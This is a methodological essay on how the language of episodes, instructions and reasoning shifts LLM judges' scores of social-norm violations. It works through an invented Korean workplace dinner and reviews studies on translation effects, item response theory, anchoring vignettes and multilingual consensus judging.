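|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | It was wrong | Wrong |
| English | No | It wasn't wrong | Not wrong |
| Japanese | *Hai* ("yes") | It wasn't wrong | Wrong |
| Japanese | *Iie* ("no") | It was wrong | Not wrong |

Suppose a judge concludes that a character did something wrong in 20 of 100 episodes. With the English question, the program counts 20 violations. If the judge follows the Japanese convention, the program counts 80, even though the judge's assessments are the same.

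Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used a fixed rule like the one above to read the first word of each reply, and another model to classify the meaning of the whole sentence. The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies to a plain question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to a negative question. Both figures are averages over the 48 combinations of model and language, and exclude replies that took no clear side.

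Three stronger judge configurations checked a sample of the disagreements after negative questions and supported the reading of the whole sentence in 93% to 96% of cases. For plain questions they supported it only about half the time, so the true rate there may be nearer 2%. The models' judgements had hardly changed, since after negative questions the story scores based on whole sentences had a median correlation of 0.94 with scores from replies with no set opening.

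What "yes" means depends on more than the language. The program treats "yes" as affirming the evaluative word in the question and "no" as denying it. The next table shows how often this was correct, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Type of question | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.21 | – | 0.41 |
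| "Do you not oppose it?" | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For "Wasn't it wrong?", the program's rule would work almost perfectly in English and fail most of the time in Chinese. The study had no matching Japanese question. On the nearest Japanese forms, the models scored 0.80 and 0.42, so they followed the textbook convention only sometimes. Even in English, the rule fails for "Do you not oppose it?" A researcher therefore can't solve the problem by reversing every Japanese answer or by keeping all negative questions in English. The Korean figures need extra caution because no native speaker reviewed the Korean questions.

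Plain questions avoid most of this, but they have a smaller bias. Let $q_w$ be the share of acts a model calls wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and $q_r$ the share it calls wrong when the question is "Was it right?" Huang and colleagues define

$$s = \frac{q_w + q_r}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_w - q_r}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the model's judgment averaged over both questions, and $b$ is its bias towards "yes", or towards "no" if negative. The bias was towards "no" in all 48 combinations and averaged −0.11. If a model calls half of the acts wrong when averaged over both questions, a bias of that size means it calls 39% wrong when asked "Was it wrong?" and 61% when asked "Was it right?" A translator who turns "Was this inappropriate?" into the smoother "Was this appropriate?" could therefore raise the share of acts judged to be violations by 22 percentage points.

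These results favour asking a norm question without a negation and having the judge choose between two complete, lettered statements. For the dinner, these could be "A: The junior spoke rudely to the senior" and "B: The junior did not speak rudely to the senior". The "not" in B is harmless because the judge chooses a statement instead of answering "yes" or "no". In the study, scores from such choices had a median correlation of 0.92 with scores from free-sentence answers to plain questions.

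Lettered statements introduce small biases of their own, as the models slightly favoured the second statement and the one that repeated the word in the question. A researcher can balance these biases by showing the statements in both orders and asking half of the questions with the opposite word. Huang and colleagues could use "right" as the opposite of "wrong", but "polite" is a poor opposite of "rude" because many remarks are neither. For manners, "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would be a safer pair, provided Korean readers agree that one of the two Korean words applies to every remark.

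## Telling the causes apart

The Seoul dinner gets −1 for social rules when everything the judge reads is in English and −4 when everything is in Korean. A mistranslated line, the missing verb endings, the judge's idea of local norms and the wording of the instructions could each explain part of that gap. A researcher can separate most of these causes by having the judge score the same dinner repeatedly, changing one thing each time. The dinner scores below are again invented.

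### Crossing the two languages

In this hypothetical example, the Korean transcript is the original, and three translators have each produced an English version. The judge scores all four texts several times with English instructions and several times with Korean ones. The table gives the average social-rules scores.

| | English instructions | Korean instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English episode | −1 | −2 |
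| Korean episode | −3 | −4 |

Let the first subscript be the language of the episode and the second that of the instructions. The effect of the episode's language is the average change down the columns, and the effect of the instructions' language is the average change along the rows:

$$\text{Episode} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{KE}-S_{EE})+(S_{KK}-S_{EK})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-2)+(-2)\big] = -2$$

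$$\text{Instructions} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{EK}-S_{EE})+(S_{KK}-S_{KE})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-1)+(-1)\big] = -1$$

So two of the three points come from putting the episode in Korean and one from putting the instructions in Korean.

The two effects add up here because Korean instructions lower the score by one point whichever version the judge reads. In practice, the effects might not add up. If the Korean instructions use *yejeol* (etiquette), they direct the judge's attention to verb endings, which only the Korean text has. The bottom right score might then be −6, so that Korean instructions would lower the score by three points for the Korean episode and one point for the English. This difference is called an interaction. When it is large, the researcher should report all four scores, because an average instruction effect of −2 would not be accurate for either version.

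The instructions should also specify the same reasoning language for the judge in all four cells, since that language could affect the score.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges, varies the language of a question and the language of the correct answer independently. Both are part of the content that the judge evaluates, so the design can't isolate the effect of the language of the judge's instructions.

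### Adding register notes and naming the norms

The episode effect of −2 still combines several causes. To separate them, the researcher keeps the instructions in English and adds information to the English episode. One version adds neutral notes on where the junior's verb endings change. Another adds the same notes and a sentence telling the judge to apply Korean workplace norms.

| What the judge reads, with English instructions | Social rules |
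|---|---|
| English episode | −1 |
| English episode with register notes | −2.5 |
| English episode with notes and Korean workplace norms named | −3 |
| Korean episode | −3 |

The notes lower the score by 1.5 points, and naming the norms lowers it by another 0.5, to the score of the Korean episode. Most of the episode effect therefore seems to come from the lost politeness marking.

The half-point drop shows only that the judge had been applying a milder standard to the English text. It is not evidence that Koreans expect more deference than other people, because the dinner takes place in Seoul in every version. The sentence should also name the norms without describing them, because "Korean juniors must defer to seniors" would practically dictate the answer. As a check, the researcher can name Danish workplaces instead. If the score drops just as much, the judge is reacting to the mention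 of norms rather than drawing on knowledge of Korea.

Translation errors are still possible in this example, even though the whole difference between the scores has been explained. The translators may have softened a line, raising the English score by half a point, while the judge's leniency towards Korean text raised the Korean score by the same amount. Comparing the three English versions would reveal the softening only if some translators had softened the line more than others. The researcher should also tell the judge which norms to apply to the Korean episode. If its score then falls from −3 to −3.5, the judge had not been fully applying Korean norms to the Korean text, and half a point between the two languages is still unexplained.

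#### The order of the steps

The shares of 1.5 and 0.5 depend on adding the notes first. If the researcher had named the norms first, the score might have fallen only from −1 to −1.2, because a judge can know that juniors in Seoul are expected to use polite endings with their seniors without knowing that this junior dropped them.

| | Norms not named | Norms named |
|---|---|---|
| No register notes | −1 | −1.2 |
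| Register notes | −2.5 | −3 |

In this order, the norms account for 0.2 points and the notes for 1.8. Neither order is more correct, because the combined effect of the notes and the norms is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging the two orders gives 1.65 for the notes and 0.35 for the norms, but this is only a convention for dividing a shared effect, so it is better to publish the four scores.

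### What native raters add

These comparisons show what changes the judge's score but not which score is right. To find that out, the researcher needs people who have worked in Seoul to score the Korean transcript on the same scale. If they give it −3.5 on average, the judge is half a point too lenient with English instructions and half a point too harsh with Korean ones.

Other readers, who know only English, can score the English episode with and without the notes. If the notes lower their scores by 0.3 points and the judge's by 1.5, the judge is probably giving the notes too much weight.

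To find a real difference in expectations, the researcher also has to change where the dinner takes place. People in Seoul could score the dinner as written, and people in Columbus could score a matching dinner set there, with an equally blunt junior.

| Comparison | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| The same text and instructions, scored again | Repeat noise |
| Several English translations of one episode | Translation artefacts that the translators don't share |
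| English episode with and without register notes | Lost politeness marking |
| English episode with and without the norms named | The norms the judge applies by default |
| One episode with English and Korean instructions | The wording of the instructions and the judge's use of the scale |
| Judge and native raters on the same Korean text | The judge's own error |
| Raters in two places on matching local episodes | Real differences in expectations |

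Replacing the raters with another model would defeat the purpose. *Questionnaires for Everyone* treats validation with real participants as a separate step that every translated questionnaire needs, however good the translation. A model's ratings may also differ little between translations. In the same paper, GPT-4 gave four established translations of a personality questionnaire average scores between 94.75 and 99.05 out of 100.

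### How many readings the conclusion needs

Suppose again that repeated readings of one text have a standard deviation of one point. With one reading per cell, the episode effect and the instruction effect each have a standard error of one point, so the instruction effect of −1 could easily be noise.

| Estimate | Value | Standard error, 1 reading per cell | Standard error, 10 readings per cell |
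|---|---|---|---|
| Episode effect | −2 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Instruction effect | −1 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Register notes | −1.5 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Naming the norms | −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Interaction | 0 | 2.00 | 0.63 |

Ten readings are enough to detect the first three effects. The effect of naming the norms would still be about the size of its standard error, and reducing that error to 0.2 would take about 50 readings per cell. More readings of one dinner also provide no evidence about other dinners, so a benchmark needs many episodes and must use the same ones in every cell.

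Researchers sometimes collect repeated scores. Mehrabi and colleagues took the most common of three scores, or their mean if all three differed. This gives a steadier score, but a researcher who keeps only that score can no longer measure the noise.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares the effect of changing the language with the variation between runs in one language, although its models answer a questionnaire about work instead of judging anyone. Switching between Lithuanian and English changed the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two runs in one language, so the language effect was real. The items kept much the same order in both languages, with a correlation of 0.889.

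### Methods from testing and survey research

Psychologists and educational researchers faced this problem long before language models. They call a measure invariant if people with the same underlying trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(X = x \mid \eta, g) = P(X = x \mid \eta)$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\eta$ the trait and $g$ the group. For a judge, $\eta$ would be how seriously a character broke the norms, and $g$ the language. Taciano Milfont and Ronald Fischer (2010) explain how to test for invariance in cross-cultural research. The usual tests assume that a score depends on the trait in a straight line:

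$$X = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

Comparing group averages requires the intercept $\tau$ and the slope $\lambda$ to be the same in every group. A level shift is a difference in $\tau$. A judge can also differ in $\lambda$, for example by taking off one and a half times as many points in Korean. Clean episodes would then stay at 0, while a −2 would become −3 and a −6 would become −9, so adding the same constant to every Korean score could not correct the difference.

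#### Items that behave differently in translation

A test can seem comparable as a whole even when some of its questions are not. A question shows differential item functioning when it is easier or harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. In a translated test, the groups are the people who take each language version.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such questions in two translated benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers. They gave 250 maths problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 exam questions in seven languages to 103 models. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

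$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

Models generally do worse in Swahili than in English, so the researchers first had to remove this overall difference. They put each language on the English scale, using as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English. On average, 48.3% of the tested maths problems and 31.8% of the tested exam questions still differed in difficulty. Maths problems became harder or easier by an average of 1.14 units of $b$. An increase of that size would lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 24%.

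Swahili raises the exam figure considerably. It had a rate of 69%, while the other five languages averaged about 24%, with Japanese at 26.6%.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular questions rather than whole languages. Their method partly guarantees this result, because the anchor questions remove any shift that all questions share. They also chose the anchors from the same data, so if the anchor questions had all become harder together, the test would not detect it. The evidence for their claim that science questions survive translation best is mixed. The difficulty ranking was more stable for science, but science and maths questions had the highest rate of differential functioning (45.1%) and the humanities had the lowest (23.5%).

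In a social benchmark, each scenario would be an item. The dinner scenario would count as functioning differently if agents lost more points on it in Korean than the general gap between the languages predicts. The general gap is $b_l$ in the earlier notation, and the extra loss is $c_{i,l}$. The test could give researchers a useful list of scenarios to inspect, but it would need many more agents than the thirteen Kang and colleagues compared.

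Flagging the questions that work differently after translation would not identify the cause. Dhar and colleagues cite Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999), who traced such differences in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural familiarity. Test designers often remove flagged questions. A social benchmark that did the same might well lose its scenes about politeness, which are the most likely to change between English and Korean.

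#### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can check how people use a scale. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate their own situation and then, on the same scale, the situations of fictional people in several short stories. Respondents in China reported more say in their government than respondents in Mexico. The order reversed once the researchers took the story ratings into account, because the Chinese respondents had applied a lower standard.

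A judge could score such vignettes along with the dinner:

| Scene | All in English | All in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague interrupts another once | −1 | −2 |
| A colleague insults another in front of the team | −3 | −5 |
| A colleague slaps another | −8 | −9 |
| The Seoul dinner | −1 | −4 |

In English, the judge scores the dinner the same as the interruption. In Korean, it scores the dinner two thirds of the way from the interruption to the insult. That position corresponds to about −2.3 on the English scale, so the gap between the two languages shrinks from 3 points to about 1.3. The other 1.7 points or so came from a difference in how the judge uses numbers.

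This works only if the judge scores the vignettes and the dinner by the same standard, and each vignette is equally serious in both versions. The second condition is hard to meet in research on norms, because interrupting a colleague may be worse in one place than another. All the vignettes should therefore take place in one named office, between colleagues of the same age and rank. Native raters should also confirm that the translations didn't make any act seem better or worse.

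### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to the crossed design in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. They separately varied the language of a moral dilemma and the language in which the model wrote its reasoning. The dilemmas were first-person stories and the models gave one of two verdicts, so the task differs from scoring a conversation.

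The researchers used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the poster acted wrongly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese ones into English. Nine models judged the stories in all four combinations. Another four judged them only where the two languages matched, because these models couldn't reason in Chinese on request or didn't show their reasoning.

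The 13 models were more lenient with everything in Chinese than with everything in English, condemning the writer about 5.6 percentage points less often on the Reddit stories. To find the source, Li and colleagues changed one language at a time and averaged the size of the change in each model's condemnation rate, ignoring its direction. The table also shows the share of individual verdicts that flipped, as an unweighted average across the nine models.

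| What changed | Rate, Reddit stories | Rate, Chinese stories | Flips, Reddit stories | Flips, Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 18% | 16% |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 6.9 points | 18% | 13% |

The paper's main result is that reasoning language changed the rates about twice as much as story language did. But it flipped no more verdicts, and on the Chinese stories it flipped fewer. Both can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel out in a rate. In a further analysis of the Reddit stories, 68% of the flips between English and Chinese reasoning went from condemnation to acquittal. Changing the reasoning language therefore partly shifted the overall condemnation rate, while changing the story language mostly changed which stories a model condemned.

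This reading also fits the researchers' estimates of how much each verdict depended on concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The concerns ranked similarly in English and Chinese, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the general severity of the verdicts changed. The researchers therefore suggest that recalibrating a model might be enough.

The exact ratio of two to one is less certain. In averages calculated from the condemnation rates listed for each model, reasoning language still has the larger effect, at 11.3 points against 7.2 on the Reddit stories and 6.2 against 2.0 on the Chinese ones. These averages differ from the reported ones. For Grok, the listed rates imply a change of 19 points from reasoning language alone, although only 12% of its verdicts reportedly flipped. A rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip, so at least one of these figures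 is probably wrong.

One model, Ernie, also contributes a lot to the average. Its condemnation rate moved by more than 20 points when the reasoning language changed, while Claude's moved by less than 3. Ernie seldom followed the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among the six models that followed it more than 90% of the time, the effects were 5.2 and 3.5 points, a ratio of about 1.5.

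#### What the reasoning instruction changed

To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" and left the rest of the task prompt unchanged. This instruction changes the language but also gives the model an identity, and in that role it may apply norms it associates with Chinese people.

In one example, a couple who had lost their apartment to medical debts were staying with relatives, who objected to the couple showering together. A model ruled against the relative who told the story when everything was in English, but ruled for her when everything was in Chinese. Its explanation in the Chinese version cited the awkwardness of shared bathing in Chinese families, although the story came from an English-language forum.

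The researchers tried to separate the two causes by asking three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. Flips fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. With only 30 stories, the drops seem to amount to about four stories for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, too few to separate the causes. The Chinese reasoning also had only about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese needs fewer characters, but the models may also have deliberated less.

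The researchers ran each condition once at temperature 0 and treat the output as deterministic. Without a repeat, we can't tell how much of the 13% to 18% flip rate would have occurred even between identical runs. A cleaner test for a social judge would be to instruct it to write its reasoning in Korean without giving it an identity.

### Whether translation explains the result

Li and colleagues argue that translation artefacts are unlikely to have caused their effects. For the effect of reasoning language, their design supports this better than the arguments they list. Half of that comparison on the Reddit stories uses the original English text under both reasoning languages, so translation errors cannot explain different verdicts in that half.

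The effect of the story's language is another matter, and none of their arguments rules out an artefact there.

- They compare a tiny average translation bias in the ratings of moral concerns (a standardised difference below 0.025) with "observed effects" above 1.6. But the 1.6 is the gap between models and people, which has nothing to do with translation. The shift between languages was 0.64. A small average bias can also conceal errors in both directions, and these would still flip verdicts.
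- They write that the Chinese stories had better translations and larger effects. Their own figures show slightly smaller language effects for those stories.
- They point out that models reacted differently to the same translations, which a uniform translation effect can't explain. But a translation error need not affect every model equally. A model that notices tone will react to a harsher phrase that another model ignores.

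Their quality checks have a similar weakness. They measured embedding similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The average was 0.71 for the Reddit stories and 0.79 for the Chinese ones. This measure mainly captures topic and meaning, so it may rate a polite refusal and a curt one as nearly identical. The researchers warn that a good translation can get a low score, and presumably a poor one can also get a high score.

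Two bilingual co-authors also read a random sample and confirmed that the translation preserved the meaning and moral framing. The paper doesn't give the size of the sample, and the review apparently didn't cover register.

Some printed examples suggest that more than register changed. The translators had instructions to adapt the culture where appropriate, and they replaced YouTube with the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message with WeChat. A model could reasonably treat these stories as set in China. In the English version of another story, a sister-in-law lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills. The Chinese version makes her sound considerably worse by saying that at around sixty she still "lies flat" there, which is slang for opting out of work.

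The best evidence against an artefact is a second translation of the Reddit stories by Google Translate. With eight models, the average effects were 7.8 points for reasoning language and 3.4 for story language, close to the original result, so the ratio doesn't depend on one translator. However, the overall shift between all-English and all-Chinese fell from −5.6 to −2.6 points. That difference was not statistically significant, but its interval runs from almost no change to 7.4 points, so the first translator may have caused a good part of the shift. The results would also agree if both translations flattened the tone. Li and colleagues concede that translation can alter framing and that differences in register remain. A version with register notes, or readers who rated only the tone, would test this directly.

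### Subtracting an offset for each language

If a judge scores Korean episodes half a point too low on average, the obvious correction is to add half a point to each score. This is easy, and it would remove the error if the judge scored every episode too low by the same amount.

It is hard to tell what the half point consists of. Suppose that ten of 100 Korean episodes contain a dropped polite ending that lowers the score by five points, and that the English versions don't show it. The Korean average is then half a point lower, even though the judge has made no mistake. Adding 0.5 to every Korean score would make 90 correct scores too high and push clean episodes above 0, the top of the scale. The ten rude episodes would still be 4.5 points below their English versions.

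An offset should therefore be calculated from vignettes that native raters consider equally serious in both languages, not from the benchmark's own averages. Each offset applies only to one judge and one version of the instructions. It isn't clear which offset to use for the Korean-American family in Chicago, who speak two languages in one conversation.

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no human labels and is based on double-centering. In general, double-centering subtracts the row average and the column average from each score in a table, then adds back the overall average. This removes whatever the scores in a row or column have in common. But without human labels, no such calculation can show whether the part it removes was an error or a correct response to the Korean text.

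### Getting the languages to agree

A judge can also compare its verdicts in several languages and reconsider when they conflict. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, call their version SEMJ, short for self-evolving multilingual judge. Despite the name, it involves no training. The judge translates the item into several languages and gives a yes-or-no verdict with a reason for each version. The program then measures the share of language pairs that agree:

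$$a = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{I}[y_i = y_j]$$

Here $K$ is the number of versions, $y_i$ is the verdict on version $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. If the agreement is too low, the judge sees all the earlier verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds. The researchers used four versions and a threshold of 0.8. With four yes-or-no verdicts, a single differing verdict lowers the agreement to 0.5, so in effect all four had to match.

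They tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B on six sets of items, each with a right answer. The table gives percentage accuracy, then agreement between languages (Fleiss' kappa).

| Test | Judge alone | Majority vote over languages | SEMJ | Kappa, alone | Kappa, SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 58.6 | 49.0 | 63.4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Filling a gap in a sentence | 67.0 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
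| Checking a translation | 49.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Story endings | 74.5 | 75.3 | 78.8 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Exam questions | 56.2 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

SEMJ improved accuracy and agreement on every test, though its accuracy on translations was still no better than guessing, since half of the answers were correct. Plain voting gained about one point on four tests and lost 10 and 17 points on the other two, where it fell to chance. SEMJ also raised the accuracy of stronger models, by 2 to 3 points on the two tests that the researchers repeated with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

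When the researchers allowed more than three rounds on the cause-and-effect test, agreement kept rising but accuracy fell. They conclude that too many rounds suppress useful disagreement. They could detect the drop in accuracy only because each item had a right answer, which relationship scores lack.

Suppose the judge reads the dinner example in Korean, English, Swedish and Norwegian. Only the Korean version shows that the junior dropped the endings, so the judge finds a violation only in Korean. A majority vote would find no violation, and so would SEMJ if the judge followed the majority. But the judge also sees the reason for the Korean verdict. If that reason mentions the endings, it works like a register note, and the judge may correct the other three verdicts.

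All such methods can erase real differences in norms. If people in Seoul and Columbus disagree about how a junior should speak, a judge that must give one verdict in every language can't represent both views. Its verdict will probably reflect the view more common in its training data, which may well be American.

Defenders of agreement can reply that social norms depend on the setting, so a dinner in Seoul should get the same score in every language. Agreement across translations then erases no cultural differences, as long as every version names the place and preserves the information about register. The judge should still apply different norms to a dinner in Columbus.

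This reply is convincing about the goal, but a judge can also reach agreement across languages by applying Columbus norms to Seoul in every language. Agreement alone would not reveal that mistake, so a researcher can add pairs of episodes that show the same behaviour in different places and that local raters scored clearly differently. If the judge's scores for these pairs move closer together after the correction, the correction has removed a real difference.
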